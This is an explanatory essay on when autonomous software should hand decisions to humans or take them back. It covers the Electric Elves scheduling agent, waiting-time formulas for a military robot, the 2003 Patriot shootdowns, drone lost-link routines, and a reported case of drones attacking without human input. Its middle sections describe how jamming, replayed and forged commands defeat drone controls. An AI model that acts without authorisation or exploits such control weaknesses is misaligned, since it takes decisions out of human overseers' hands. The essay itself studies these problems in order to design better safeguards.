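The researchers also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and calculated the best plan for each. In 70 per cent of cases, the best plan transferred control more than once. If waiting did very little harm, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to whoever would make it best and leave it there. If waiting did a lot of harm, the plan usually gave that person a brief chance to answer before the software took over.

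### Ten users and nearly 700 meetings

The new version worked out a plan for each type of meeting and switched steps as the user moved around. It could postpone a meeting at most three times. Ten people used it heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays without being told to.

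Scerri and colleagues report that the software never repeated the earlier mistakes. Its errors were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes sooner than necessary. This is encouraging, but the developers were among the users, and the paper reports no side-by-side trial of the old and new versions. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early, in case the software decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

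Friday also ran auctions to choose who would give the next research talk, and a simple time limit was good enough for deciding when to stop waiting for bids. The meetings were alike, and bids arrived in much the same pattern each time. Bidding could last for days, but a three-line program that asked, waited and then decided closed the auctions within hours of when the full planner did. The five-minute limit had failed because it applied to decisions that differed widely in importance and in how quickly users replied.

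### A worked example for a military vehicle

The same reasoning gives a waiting time for a military robot. In an invented example, an uncrewed vehicle on an open road receives two contradictory orders and asks an officer which to follow. Its fallback is to drive to cover.

- The officer's decision is worth 10, and the fallback is worth 6.
- Each second of delay costs 0.1, because enemy artillery may find the vehicle.
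- If the radio link works, a reply takes 10 seconds on average and follows an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of a reply in the next second is always about one in ten, however long the vehicle has already waited.
- The link is dead with probability p, and the vehicle cannot tell a dead link from a slow officer.

The vehicle should wait one more second if the expected gain exceeds the loss from the delay, which is 0.1. An answer is worth 4 more than the fallback. If q is the chance that the link works, the chance of an answer in the next second is about q/10, so the expected gain is 0.4q. Waiting is worthwhile while q is above one quarter.

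The longer a vehicle waits without an answer, the lower q becomes. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each send a request and p is 0.3, so 700 links work and 300 are dead. After 19.5 seconds, 600 vehicles have their answers. Only 100 of the 400 still waiting, or one quarter, have a working link, so all 400 should drive to cover.

For any p, the share of working links that are still silent after T seconds is e^(−T/10). The chance that a silent link works is then

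q = (1 − p)e^(−T/10) ÷ [p + (1 − p)e^(−T/10)].

Setting q to one quarter gives the best waiting time:

T = 10 × ln[3(1 − p)/p] seconds.

| Chance that the link is dead | Best waiting time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 33.0 seconds | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 19.5 seconds | 7.2 |
| 0.6 | 6.9 seconds | 6.2 |
| 0.75 or more | None | 6.0 |

The deadline does not have to be exact. At p = 0.3, any limit between 10 and 30 seconds gives an expected value of at least 7. But a vehicle that waits 70 seconds does no better on average than one that never asks. If the link is dead, a vehicle with no limit stays on the road until something hits it.

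### Why silence matters

The first row of the table has no time limit because the link certainly works. After a minute of silence, an answer is as likely to come in the next second as it was in the first, so if waiting was worthwhile then, it still is. Scerri and colleagues conclude more generally that software that has handed over a decision should never take it back if the chance of a reply stays constant and the harm from waiting does not accelerate.

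People waiting on the telephone face a similar problem. Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, studied callers who cannot see how long the queue is. In their basic model, a rational caller either hangs up immediately or never does. Callers have a reason to give up after a while only if the model allows for unusual congestion or a failure, because a long wait then suggests that something has gone wrong. The vehicle likewise has a reason to stop waiting after a while, because its link may be dead.

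A deadline can also make sense when the link works perfectly, if the harm from delay grows faster as time passes. *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues* finds that, even without any failure, callers give up after a finite time if each extra minute of waiting is worse for them than the last. If an enemy column will reach the vehicle in a minute, the vehicle has to move before then, whether or not the officer is about to reply.

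Gaining time also changes the deadline. If the vehicle can reverse behind a wall and still ask from there, the penalty for each second of waiting might fall from 0.1 to 0.05. At p = 0.3 it should then wait 27.9 seconds, and the move is worthwhile if its own penalty is less than about 0.66. At p = 0.9 the move has no value, because the vehicle should not wait for an answer anyway. The move is also worth a little less if the link is certain to work, since the officer will probably answer soon. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where gaining time helped most if a reply was neither very likely nor very unlikely.

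### Numbers that nobody may know

The example depends on values that an army may be unable to supply. Nobody can look up what an officer's decision is worth, and the vehicle may have no information about what is at stake in either order. Moderate errors in these values change the best wait less than one might expect. If the fallback is worth 8 instead of 6, the best wait at p = 0.3 falls from 19.5 seconds to 8.5. If it is worth 2, the wait rises to 27.9 seconds.

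Delay does more harm in an emergency. If the penalty for each second of delay is 0.2, the vehicle should wait 8.5 seconds, and if it is 0.4, the vehicle should not wait at all. Friday's plans also involved asking users less often when the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting became very high. This result is worrying for a weapon, because the calculation removes the human from the most urgent decisions, which may include whether to fire.

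A commander could avoid some of the guesswork by choosing the deadline directly, then using the formula to check what her choice implies. If she sets a deadline of 60 seconds at p = 0.3 and keeps the other values, she is treating each second of delay as a loss of about 0.002, less than a fortieth of the figure in the example. She may decide that this is far too low for a vehicle under artillery fire.

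The example also gives every human answer the same value. Electric Elves similarly treated users' replies as correct. But people and machines may see a situation differently and reach inconsistent decisions, one of the problems that *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) set out to address. An officer who has not been following the battle may answer quickly and be wrong. The officer may also have other requests to deal with, as Waymo's remote assistants did, but Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each decision in isolation.

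### If the fallback may never be an attack

Suppose the vehicle is waiting for a human to decide whether to fire on an approaching truck, and the 6 is the value of letting its software decide instead. Many people would object that a machine should not decide to kill someone, regardless of the estimated values, so better estimates would not answer their objection.

Electric Elves handled such limits by letting users forbid particular actions, and a ban took priority over any gain in expected value. Some users banned Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to leave certain decisions to them. Even a penalty of a trillion for acting alone could not have replaced a ban, because the value of waiting indefinitely was as low as −2 × 10¹⁷.

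With a ban on attacking without approval, the designer removes the attack from the list of fallbacks and uses the best option that remains. Suppose this is withdrawing, and it is worth 2. The officer's answer is now worth 8 more than the fallback, so the vehicle should keep waiting until the chance that the link works falls to one eighth. The formula becomes

T = 10 × ln[7(1 − p)/p] seconds.

Under the ban, the vehicle withdraws without firing when time runs out. The best wait rises to 27.9 seconds at p = 0.3 and 15.4 seconds at p = 0.6, and reaches zero only at p = 0.875. At p = 0.3, the ban lowers the expected value from 7.2 to 5.8. This is a real loss if the software's decisions to fire are as good as the assumed value of 6 implies, but a supporter of the ban could accept the loss or dispute that value.

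If the fallback is to hold fire on the spot, the vehicle does the same thing before and after the deadline, and the truck gets closer either way, so there is no reason to stop listening for an answer. A time limit is still useful for triggering other steps, such as trying a second radio or warning nearby soldiers not to count on the vehicle's gun.

Bans can also conflict with orders. If an Electric Elves user required one action and forbade another, and Friday could not satisfy both, the planning method kept the ban, broke the requirement, and could alert the user. If bans ruled out every action in some situation, the method treated that situation as forbidden and avoided earlier steps that might lead to it. Under the same method, a vehicle that may neither fire without approval nor leave its post would not take up a post where it could lose contact while the enemy approached, and the officer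 would learn of the problem before the vehicle set out.

### An enemy can change the odds

An office user who does not reply is usually just busy, but on a battlefield an enemy may have caused the silence by jamming the radio. If jamming raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 and the vehicle still waits up to 19.5 seconds, the expected value falls to about 5.9, which is worse than never asking. If the vehicle detects the jamming and adjusts, it waits only 6.9 seconds. A shorter wait is the right response to a poor link, but it also lets the enemy trigger the fallback sooner.

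The fallback needs to be acceptable even at a moment the enemy has chosen. If the fallback is to withdraw from a bridge, the enemy can jam the radio for a few seconds and then cross. If it is to attack, the enemy can wait until civilians are in front of the gun before jamming the radio.

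## Patriot crews in 2003 and the human who receives control

The waiting-time calculation assumes that an officer who replies in time will usually decide better than the machine. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen, even though the crews had the authority to stop their air defence missiles from firing and one crew had about a minute to think.

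Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). An operator must approve each attack in semi-automatic mode and can veto attacks in automatic mode. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

### A Tornado taken for a missile

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

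The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the crew had about one minute to decide and followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. But they were missing a good deal of information:

- The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
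- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The battery could send an encrypted IFF challenge, but it did not have the codes for an unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

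The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could not have known this, and if the symbol on the screen had been right, waiting could have killed them.

US Central Command found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command officials blamed the aircraft's faulty IFF for the misidentification. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how the Army used it.

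### An order to get ready that fired a missile

After the Tornado, commanders had the launchers put on standby so that someone could take a second look before any launch. The software could stay in automatic mode, because it could not fire from a launcher on standby. Hawley describes what happened on 2 April:

1. The system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The report was false, and investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar.
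2. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an engagement but had not decided to fire.
3. The batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
4. The interceptor's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

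The pilot, Nathan White, died. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, is less sure why the missile hit the jet, and says Army investigators still could not explain it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different official account, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. In both accounts, the people involved thought they were dealing with a missile.

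If Hawley is right, the director did not mean to fire at anything. He meant "ready" as an order for the launchers to prepare and wait, but it removed the only thing stopping an automatic launch. He either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

The software could not detect this conflict between an order and a standing instruction. It had been told to fire at ballistic missiles and then to make the launchers ready, and it could do both. The director's intention to wait was not recorded anywhere. A machine that hands back control only when its orders contradict each other would therefore also have fired.

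Designers could prevent this by adding a separate state in which a launcher is ready but cannot fire without a further command. They could also make the software display the effect of an order before carrying it out. In this case, it would have displayed that readying the launchers would start an attack on the reported missile.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

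### Authority without effective control

The Tornado's case shows that some of the ICRC's conditions for human intervention can be met without the others. The Patriot crew had a mechanism for holding fire and a little time, but they lacked awareness of the situation. Their training also discouraged them from using the time they had.

That training did not suit the 2003 war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

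If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and never missed a real one, then over 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. If the enemy had fired 400 missiles, only about 1 per cent would have been wrong. A crew that had learned to trust the system in exercises with many missiles and few friendly aircraft would therefore trust it far too much in Iraq. Two of the Patriot's 11 actual engagements there, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

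Hawley says the Army made things worse after the 1991 Gulf War by using less experienced crews and training them less, because it believed the automation worked. He had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the shootings, a general asked him how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at monitoring a machine that almost always works, and that a badly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice.

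Much of his evidence comes from one weapon and his own career, and he was trying to win an argument with the Army. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised how crews were taught to trust the system.

### Reaching the controls and understanding the situation

Someone who takes over from a machine has to notice the alert, understand the situation, choose what to do and act. Noticing and acting may take a few seconds, but understanding can take much longer.

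Scharre gives the example of Apollo 13. When an oxygen tank exploded, the astronauts immediately heard a bang and felt a jolt. They and the ground controllers then spent 17 minutes tracing the cause of the strange instrument readings, although the astronauts were highly trained and could feel how the spacecraft was handling.

The US Navy had a similar delay in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, though such an order takes a couple of seconds to speak.

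Automation can lengthen this delay because, according to Hawley, operators who no longer do a task themselves are slower to notice that something is wrong and then take longer to regain control. Shorter training adds to the problem because operators need to know how the software reaches its decisions to correct them.

Now suppose the robot at the bridge still has a radio link and asks an officer to choose between the captain's order and the major's within 60 seconds. He takes 5 seconds to notice the request, 40 to read the orders and look at the camera picture, 20 to think and 2 to reply, so his answer comes 7 seconds late. If he had been following the robot and needed only 10 seconds to understand the problem, he would have answered with 23 seconds to spare. A test that measured only how quickly he could press a button would have recorded 2 seconds in both cases.

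He could also meet the deadline by pressing the button without understanding anything, but that would add nothing to the machine's choice.

An officer needs some of the necessary understanding before the alert. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report any attack to his superiors. As Scharre recounts, Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could not have learned this from his screen. He succeeded because he already knew what an attack should look like and was willing to doubt the computer.

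### What a usable request contains

A machine can help an officer understand sooner what he is being asked, though it can't give him Petrov's judgement. A request about contradictory orders needs to include at least four items. In this version of the bridge example, enemy vehicles could arrive at 6:46, and the robot needs two minutes to get clear.

| Item | At the bridge | What can happen without it |
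|---|---|---|
| The conflicting orders, in their original words | Hold the bridge until noon; withdraw two kilometres | The officer confirms one order without knowing about the other |
| Who sent each order, and when | The captain at 6:00, the major at 6:40 | He cannot judge whose order takes precedence or whom to call |
| The deadline for an answer | 6:44 | He replies at 6:45, when the robot can no longer get away |
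| What the machine will do if nobody replies | Stay on the bridge and hold fire | He assumes that the robot will withdraw, and sends nobody to help it |

The deadline is the last moment when the robot can still carry out either answer, which comes before the enemy arrives.

The Patriot cases suggest two additions to the request. The F/A-18 was lost because an order had an effect the director did not expect, so the request should state which mode the machine is in and what each answer will make it do. The officer should also choose between "hold" and "withdraw", because the software can act on a "yes" or a "ready" in a way he did not intend.

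The request should also list what the machine has not checked. A message that the Tornado had given no IFF reply would have been accurate but misleading. A more useful message would have stated that the aircraft had not answered the encrypted challenge, that the codes for the other challenge were missing, and that the battery had no direct link to headquarters. The crew might still have fired, but they would have had a reason to doubt the label on the screen.

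All of this has to be short. At four words a second, an officer needs 15 seconds to read 60 words, so the robot should show the camera pictures and full message logs only if the officer asks for them. The request should also go to one officer with authority over both senders, because if it goes to the captain and the major separately, they may send back two more contradictory orders.

The JAUS request for control has no room for any of this, so designers would need a separate message.

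### When there is no time to ask

Even a well-designed request is useless if the operator has no time to read it before the attack ends. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that some defences need a high level of automation. His main example is a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires so many ballistic missiles at once that human operators cannot cope. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 15 seconds to check each one, he can check only four. In such an attack, trusting the automation too little can do as much harm as trusting it too much.

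The Patriot's record in 2003 gives this argument some support. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements against enemy missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force prohibited Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

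The Defense Science Board nevertheless recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Whether this conflicts with Hawley's view that people cannot reliably supervise such a system depends on when they are asked to step in. A last-second veto demands vigilance he considers unrealistic, but hours before that, people can choose the firing mode or decide which kinds of target the system may attack on its own.

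The usual reply to the argument from speed is that people can set limits beforehand even if they can't approve every shot. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on AI in warfare, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. It recommends that the military certify systems before awarding contracts, so that design choices can be reviewed while they can still be changed.

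Several precautions might have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry thought that the classification criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that the aircraft might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The F/A-18 is a harder case because two limits were already in place. The automatic mode applied only to ballistic missiles, but the system reported a missile that did not exist. The launchers were on standby, but a single order removed that limit. A limit on where the system may fire would not have relied on correct identification, but it would have had to cover everything the interceptor's seeker might find along its path. It would also have left a gap in the defences that a real missile could pass through.

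## An armed drone that lost its link, and orders under jamming

The Patriot crews could still send commands to their launchers, but in September 2009 the US Air Force lost that ability with an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone flown by satellite, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) states that the drone was on course to leave the country, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in the remote north. The drone hit a mountainside at about 5:30 a.m. on 13 September, with no reports of civilian injuries.

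Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* called the Reaper shootdown the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone. A spokesman told the magazine that commanders gave the order only after trying every way to regain control. Harwood reported in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* that the Air Force did not know how or why its operators had lost control of the aircraft.

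*F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) relays a more complicated account, which The New York Times later drew from leaked Pentagon documents. An F-15E fighter fired a Sidewinder missile that took out the Reaper's engine before the drone could reach Tajikistan. The ground controller then regained control at the last minute and steered the drone into the mountain. If this is right, the link came back after commanders had already decided to destroy the aircraft, and the controller could do little more than choose where it crashed.

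### What a drone does when the link goes silent

Most drones have a routine for a lost link. In outline, it has four steps:

1. **Detect the silence.** The control station sends signals continuously, so the drone's software can distinguish a broken link from a pilot who is not touching the controls.
2. **Wait.** A timer starts when the signals stop. Most outages last only a few seconds, and a drone that turned for home each time would rarely finish a mission.
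3. **Hold.** The drone circles to give the link time to recover.
4. **Follow a longer-term fallback.** If the silence continues, the drone returns to base, continues its mission, or ends the flight by landing or crashing.

The Washington Post's *War zones*, an investigation of more than 400 major crashes of US military drones since 2001, reports that a drone that loses its link circles until the link returns and, in the worst case, flies back to its launch base. Several pilots were so used to outages that they became nervous only when one had lasted a few minutes.

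The routine does not always work. In July 2008 a ground station lost power while its crews were flying three Predators, an older and smaller type of armed drone, over Afghanistan. When the screens came back several minutes later, two of the drones were circling as planned and the third had disappeared. In more than a quarter of the accidents the Post examined, the link failed around the time of the crash. The lost links may not have caused those crashes, because an electrical fault can both cut a drone's link and bring it down.

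The pilot sets up part of the routine in advance by entering an "emergency mission" for the aircraft to fly if the link fails, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Predator lost in September 2017. A new crew had been in the cockpit for about a minute when they lost contact with that aircraft. Radar controllers and a nearby fighter searched along the emergency route without a certain sighting. Investigators never found the wreckage or learned why the link had failed.

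### When the fallback contradicts the last order

An emergency mission is also an order, and it can be out of date. Suppose that at 5:00 a pilot enters one that tells a drone to circle for ten minutes and then fly home along a river valley. At 6:30 an officer orders the drone to keep out of the valley, because friendly artillery will fire across it from 6:50. The link fails at 6:45. Ten minutes later the drone follows the 5:00 mission and flies home through the valley, into the artillery fire.

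The officer's order was later and more specific, so two of the three rules for ranking orders would have favoured it. But a simple lost-link routine runs the stored route as soon as the timer expires, without ranking orders. To prevent this, the control software could check the emergency mission against every new restriction and, if they conflict, prompt the pilot to change the mission while the link still works.

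Any of the four fallbacks can clash with what an officer wants:

| Fallback | An order it can contradict | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Leave the area by 7:00 | The drone circles where other aircraft are about to attack |
| Return | Watch the road until another drone arrives | Soldiers lose the warning they were relying on |
| Continue | Turn back, sent just after the link failed | The drone carries out a mission that the officer has cancelled |
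| End the flight | Bring the aircraft home | The drone crashes on people whom its makers did not expect to be there |

Continuing is the only one of the four options that can end in an attack nobody wants any more, though it looks like the most obedient because the drone does what its last order requires.

Ending the flight may be the safest choice if the drone would otherwise leave the country or fall on a town. According to The Washington Post, pilots deliberately flew drones with failing engines into mountainsides six times between 2006 and 2012, following military guidelines that this was safer than risking a crash near people. Those pilots could choose the mountain because they still had a link. A drone that has lost its link needs a stored crash site, and someone may have camped there since the pilot chose it.

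### How jammers use the fallback

An enemy who knows a drone's fallback can trigger it. In the Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret describes how his unit jams Russian drones. Some keep flying when they lose their signal, while others turn back to the last place where it was stable. The unit jams a drone of the second type until it turns back, then stops jamming until it comes forward again. Repeating this can keep the drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

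The drone oscillates like Asimov's robot on Mercury, but here an enemy causes the oscillation on purpose. Each turn is a correct response to the signal at that moment. The drone's makers could break the cycle by limiting the number of attempts, after which the drone would go home or take another route.

Jamming removes messages, but an enemy can also interfere with orders in less obvious ways:

- **Delay.** An order reaches the drone after the situation has changed, for example because the control station stored it during an outage and sent it when the link returned.
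- **Replay.** The enemy records a genuine order and transmits it again later.
- **Forgery.** The enemy composes an order and sends it in the operator's name.

For a time, Secret's unit forged a command that told Russian drones to reconnect to their operators. A drone that received it disconnected from its controller, failed to reconnect, and fell to the ground. Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the Ukrainian jammer maker Kvertus, writes in Novyny.LIVE's *Why electronic warfare support systems take off in 2026* that Russia keeps adding protection against injected commands. Filimonov has a commercial interest in this claim, but Secret also says that his own unit can lose the ability to bring down a type of drone overnight.

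### What a valid code proves

The usual protection against forgery is authentication. The control station and the drone share a secret key. The station combines the key with each order to calculate a short code, which it sends with the order, and the drone's software repeats the calculation. If the two codes match, the order came from someone with the key and nobody has altered it on the way. An enemy without the key has to guess the code, and each guess at a 64-bit code has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right.

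A replayed order passes this test because it is genuine. The station can number its orders, and the drone can reject any number that is not higher than the last. This stops an enemy from repeating an order the drone has already received, but not from delivering one it missed. Suppose the captain orders the robot at the bridge to withdraw at 7:00. The enemy jams the robot's receiver and records the order elsewhere. The captain gets no confirmation, learns that reinforcements are coming, and decides that the robot should stay. At 7:30 the enemy stops jamming and transmits the recording. The robot leaves because the order's code is valid and its number is higher than the last.

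A time stamp and an expiry time would prevent this. If the order had expired at 7:05, the robot would have rejected it. But the check depends on the robot's clock. If orders expire after 30 seconds and the clock is 40 seconds slow, the robot will accept orders up to 70 seconds old. If the clock is 40 seconds fast, it will reject every order, even one the captain has just sent. Many machines set their clocks by satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can also jam or imitate.

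None of these checks can reveal an order that never arrived. If a weapon has a valid order to attack a building at 8:00 and an officer cancels the attack at 7:50 while the radio is jammed, the weapon can't detect the cancellation. An army could make attack orders expire unless an officer keeps renewing them, so that losing contact would stop the attack. The enemy could then stop any attack by jamming the renewals, but many commanders might prefer that to bombing a building after calling off the attack.

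An order can also pass authentication when the captain is a prisoner with a gun to her head, or when a soldier has taken the key from her body. Armies can give officers a second code that secretly signals duress, but it helps only if the officer dares to use it and the captors don't know about it. Authentication also can't catch a mistake by a poorly informed sender. The order that readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 was genuine, but on Hawley's account the officer who gave it did not expect it to fire a missile.

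### Protecting the command to stop

Protecting a stop command less than an attack command would help an officer who sees children entering a target and needs to get the command through a noisy link immediately, perhaps from a borrowed radio. But an enemy can exploit the weaker protection, as Lin and colleagues warned about kill switches. The forged reconnect command had the same effect on Russian drones as a stolen kill switch would have.

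Designers can reduce the conflict by limiting the effect of the stop command that requires the least authentication. If that command only makes a drone hold fire, a forged one may spoil one attack, but the drone survives and its operator can correct the error. A command that cuts the engine should require stronger authentication, since nobody can reverse it after the drone crashes.

### Losses to jamming in Ukraine

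Estimates of how many drones jamming stops come mostly from people involved in the war, and they measure different things. The presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that jamming diverted about 40 per cent of the Russian drones attacking Kyiv in early autumn 2026, according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE relayed in *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești* (Dima, 2026). EFE also gives an estimate that jamming and air defence together intercept about 87 per cent of Russian drones, but that figure is a poor measure of jamming alone because it includes drones that missiles and guns destroyed.

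*Engines of war* cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view strike drones fail to reach their targets. A pilot steers these small drones through an onboard camera. The institute says the rate depends on the pilot's skill and the target's location, so jamming accounts for only some of the failures.

Jamming an attack drone may save its intended target but leave an armed aircraft flying over a city. Russia began guiding some of its long-range Shahed attack drones by radio, and Ukraine built a system to jam that link too. Beskrestnov explained that the jammed drones can lose their direction and keep flying over Kyiv and the surrounding area instead of crashing, because their makers programmed them to continue after losing the signal.

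### Drones that finish the attack

Other drones need the link only until a pilot has chosen a target. The Kyiv Independent reports that some Geran drones, the Russian-made version of the Shahed, use cameras to steer towards a target the pilot has selected. If jamming then cuts the link, the onboard software can complete the attack.

A person approved this attack but can no longer withdraw the approval. A drone that flies at 50 metres a second and loses its link two kilometres from the target has 40 seconds left to fly. If a bus pulls up beside the target during that time, the pilot can't see it or call off the attack, and the drone keeps following its last valid order.

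With more capable software, an operator can hand control to the drone earlier. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it finds the target by itself. He expects operators to remain necessary for some time, because an error during a flight of, say, 200 kilometres could lead the drone to threaten civilians or its own side.

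There is little evidence that drones have gone further and chosen people to kill by themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications around mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human input. Ukraine has not confirmed this and officially does not field such systems.

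CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. It used a demanding definition of autonomy, the ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. A single test by ten drones might not meet that definition. Filimonov also wrote that no mass-produced drones able to hunt without an operator had appeared in 2025. This may be hard to confirm or refute because, as Small Wars Journal points out, a weapon that cuts its link may leave no video or operator's log.

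### Getting permission back

A weapon that loses its link or its view of a target should usually be allowed to do less. Deciding when to restore its permissions is harder. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, addressed this in an August 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that the permission state, the set of actions the software may carry out at a given moment without fresh human input, should shrink at once when the evidence behind it fails and expand again slowly.

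His example is a loitering munition that may attack within limits approved by a commander. Its link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys degrade its picture of the ground. The software correctly withdraws the permission to attack. Then one good position update arrives, or the link briefly returns. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, it may restore that permission immediately, although most of the evidence is still poor.

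Oktenli calls it "permission flapping" when this happens repeatedly. In the invented timeline below, a weapon may attack only while its link works. One version of the software restores permission as soon as the link returns, and the other waits for 30 seconds of unbroken contact.

| Time | Link | Immediate recovery | Recovery after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Working | May attack | May attack |
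| 10 seconds | Fails | May not attack | May not attack |
| 14 seconds | Returns | May attack | May not attack |
| 17 seconds | Fails | May not attack | May not attack |
| 22 seconds | Returns | May attack | May not attack |
| 24 seconds | Fails | May not attack | May not attack |
| 31 seconds | Returns and stays | May attack | May not attack |
| 61 seconds | Still working | May attack | May attack |

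With immediate recovery, permission changes six times, and the weapon could fire during two short gaps in the interference. An enemy who controls the jammer could open one of those gaps when a decoy or a civilian vehicle is in view. With the slower rule, permission changes only twice, but the weapon is still barred from attacking for 30 seconds after the link has recovered for good.

The delay works like the margin that kept Vanderelst and Winfield's robot from turning round. Oktenli does not propose one waiting time for every weapon, because a short-range defence against a mass missile attack would need a different rule from a munition flying near civilians. Permission might return after a sustained period of good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, fresh input from an operator, or a combination of these.

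He also wants regained permission to keep depending on the evidence that justified it. If a weapon regains permission to attack a truck, and its tracking software then confuses that truck with another one driving past, the permission should lapse because the track has changed. He concentrates on evidence, but orders need similar treatment. Once the link returns, the control station could resend the orders in force before the weapon acts on those it already holds, in case an officer cancelled one during the outage.

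Finally, testers should attack the recovery process itself, for example with pulses of jamming, and plot what the weapon may do from moment to moment. Oktenli considers all this compatible with the US directive on autonomous weapons. His article argues for requirements and tests but reports no trial of a weapon built this way.

### Does jamming then create a sanctuary?

If a weapon loses its permission to attack whenever the evidence is poor, an enemy can stay safe from it by jamming continuously. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking the weapon's sensors and communications, and that full permission would only let the weapon act on bad information, without defeating the jamming.

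He proposes that designers decide before the mission what a weapon may still do under jamming. It might lose permission to attack but continue to navigate, watch, track a target, move, relay data or return to a set area. It should lose only the permissions that depend on evidence it can no longer rely on. It could also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors support the identification.

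This suggests that a weapon can be useful without full permission. But the weapon still won't attack the enemy, and its remaining functions may be less useful than they seem. Tracking a tank helps if another weapon can attack it, but jamming may stop the tracker from passing on the tank's position. A munition also has limited fuel. The Russian drones that Secret's unit sent back and forth could still fly and steer, but they achieved nothing. Moving and returning therefore also need protection against flapping.

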